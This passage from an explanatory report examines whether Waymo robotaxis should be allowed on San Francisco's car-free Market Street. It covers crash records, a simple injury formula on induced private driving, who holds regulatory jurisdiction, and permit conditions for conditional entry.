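In two more serious cases that summer, a human driver hit the pedestrian first. In Los Angeles in July, a car struck someone pushing a cart across the road, then swerved into a Waymo, according to the company's account in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). In Dallas in August, a car hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to police quoted in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Neither account suggests that the robotaxi caused the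 crash.

Investigators have also found that Waymo's cars drove past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing, when children may be crossing. Crash counts do not include these incidents, and Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the company finished installing a software fix in November 2025, but that most of the reported incidents happened later. Regulators began examining the fix in November 2026.

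### Why a safer driver may not mean a safer street

Comparing robotaxis with human-driven cars makes sense on ordinary roads, where a robotaxi may replace such a car. But many robotaxi trips on Market Street would not replace any car, so, as Mission Local put it, Waymo has to be better there than almost no cars.

The effect on injuries depends on three changes in traffic:

change in injuries = r × M + h × (P − T)

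M is the distance robotaxis drive on the street, P is the distance driven by private cars that follow them onto the street, and T is the distance driven by the taxis that robotaxis replace. The injury-crash rates per mile are r for robotaxis and h for human drivers. Waymo puts r at 0.67 and h at 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco, so h is about ten times r.

If robotaxis made 1,000 trips a day along one mile of the street, they would drive 365,000 miles a year and, at Waymo's average rate, be involved in about one injury crash every four years. Even if Market Street were five times as risky per mile as the streets Waymo usually uses, they would be involved in just over one injury crash a year, compared with the present 46. The direct danger seems small, though not zero.

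But by this formula, one mile driven by a private car causes as many injuries as ten miles driven by robotaxis. If the robotaxis encouraged private drivers to add 36,500 miles a year, or 100 trips a day along the same mile, those drivers would cause as many injuries as all the robotaxis. Injuries would fall if every ten robotaxi miles replaced more than one mile driven by human taxi drivers, and no private cars followed. This assumes that taxi drivers crash as often as other people. Waymo says no public data exist to compare its cars with taxis.

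The SFMTA's count of illegal private cars could therefore matter more for safety than its count of robotaxi crashes. Its staff were still analysing the traffic citations in December 2025.

### Who decides where robotaxis may go

In California, the state decides whether driverless cars may operate, and it does not need a city's consent. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for the vehicles and approves where and in what conditions they may drive, while the California Public Utilities Commission licenses companies to carry paying passengers. In August 2023, the commission approved round-the-clock paid service in San Francisco over the objections of the city's transport and fire officials.

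San Francisco could ban private cars from Market Street because a city still has power over its own streets. But Viktoriya Wise, who runs the SFMTA's streets division, told the board that Waymo was in effect outside the agency's jurisdiction because the ban covered only privately owned cars. The Bicycle Coalition wants the board to close this loophole. A rule that applied to all commercial passenger cars would probably be easier to defend in court than one aimed only at driverless cars, which the state reserves for itself to regulate.

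The mayor did not formally control the street either. Closing it had required votes by the SFMTA board and the city's Board of Supervisors, and Lurie's office told Mission Local that his invitation had not changed the law. The limits on hours and stops came from an agreement with the companies.

After stalled Waymos added to gridlock on the Fourth of July, Lurie asked California's transportation secretary for stricter robotaxi rules during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* reports that robotaxis faced restrictions in October during Fleet Week, a naval festival, and that transit officials described the restrictions as a lesson from July.

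British local authorities have more say. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the national government approves the vehicles, but a taxi-like service also needs consent from the local licensing authority, such as Transport for London. Under Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving, a federal agency approves the vehicle, and an authority chosen by each state approves the area where it will operate. In both countries, officials can consider a particular place before a service starts there.

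### Keeping robotaxis out or admitting them on conditions

One argument for keeping robotaxis out of walkable centres is that they add little, since most passengers could walk from a nearby street. A strict rule is also easier to enforce. According to *Fact Sheet*, planners kept Uber and Lyft out under the original ban because officers couldn't tell their cars from private ones. Each exception also makes it harder for drivers to know who may enter.

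Safety alone is a weak reason to exclude robotaxis from a street that admits taxis. If Waymo's figures are roughly right, its cars are less likely than a human-driven taxi to injure a pedestrian. A city that wants fewer vehicles among its pedestrians would have to limit taxis too, or explain why taxis should have priority. It could argue that taxis are few and that a robotaxi fleet could grow quickly. The case for exclusion is stronger in a square with no kerbs or crossings, because Waymo's record comes almost entirely from ordinary roads.

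Regulated entry would preserve door-to-door access for people who can't manage the walk. Permits could limit entry to robotaxis carrying or collecting a disabled passenger, which would keep out other empty cars. They could also cap the number of vehicles, set a low speed limit and ban stops that block a bus or bicycle lane. A robotaxi operator can program these limits into its whole fleet, whereas a city has to persuade or fine thousands of human drivers. The city could also charge operators for the space. Kucera (2026), in *Op-Ed*, objects to giving one of the world's most valuable companies free use of kerbs that residents pay for.

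These conditions would work only if the city could enforce them. San Francisco's agreement with the companies covered hours and stops, but the problem came from private drivers, who were not party to the agreement. A city that admits robotaxis to a car-free street may therefore need cameras or officers at the entrances, and should count private cars before the service starts.
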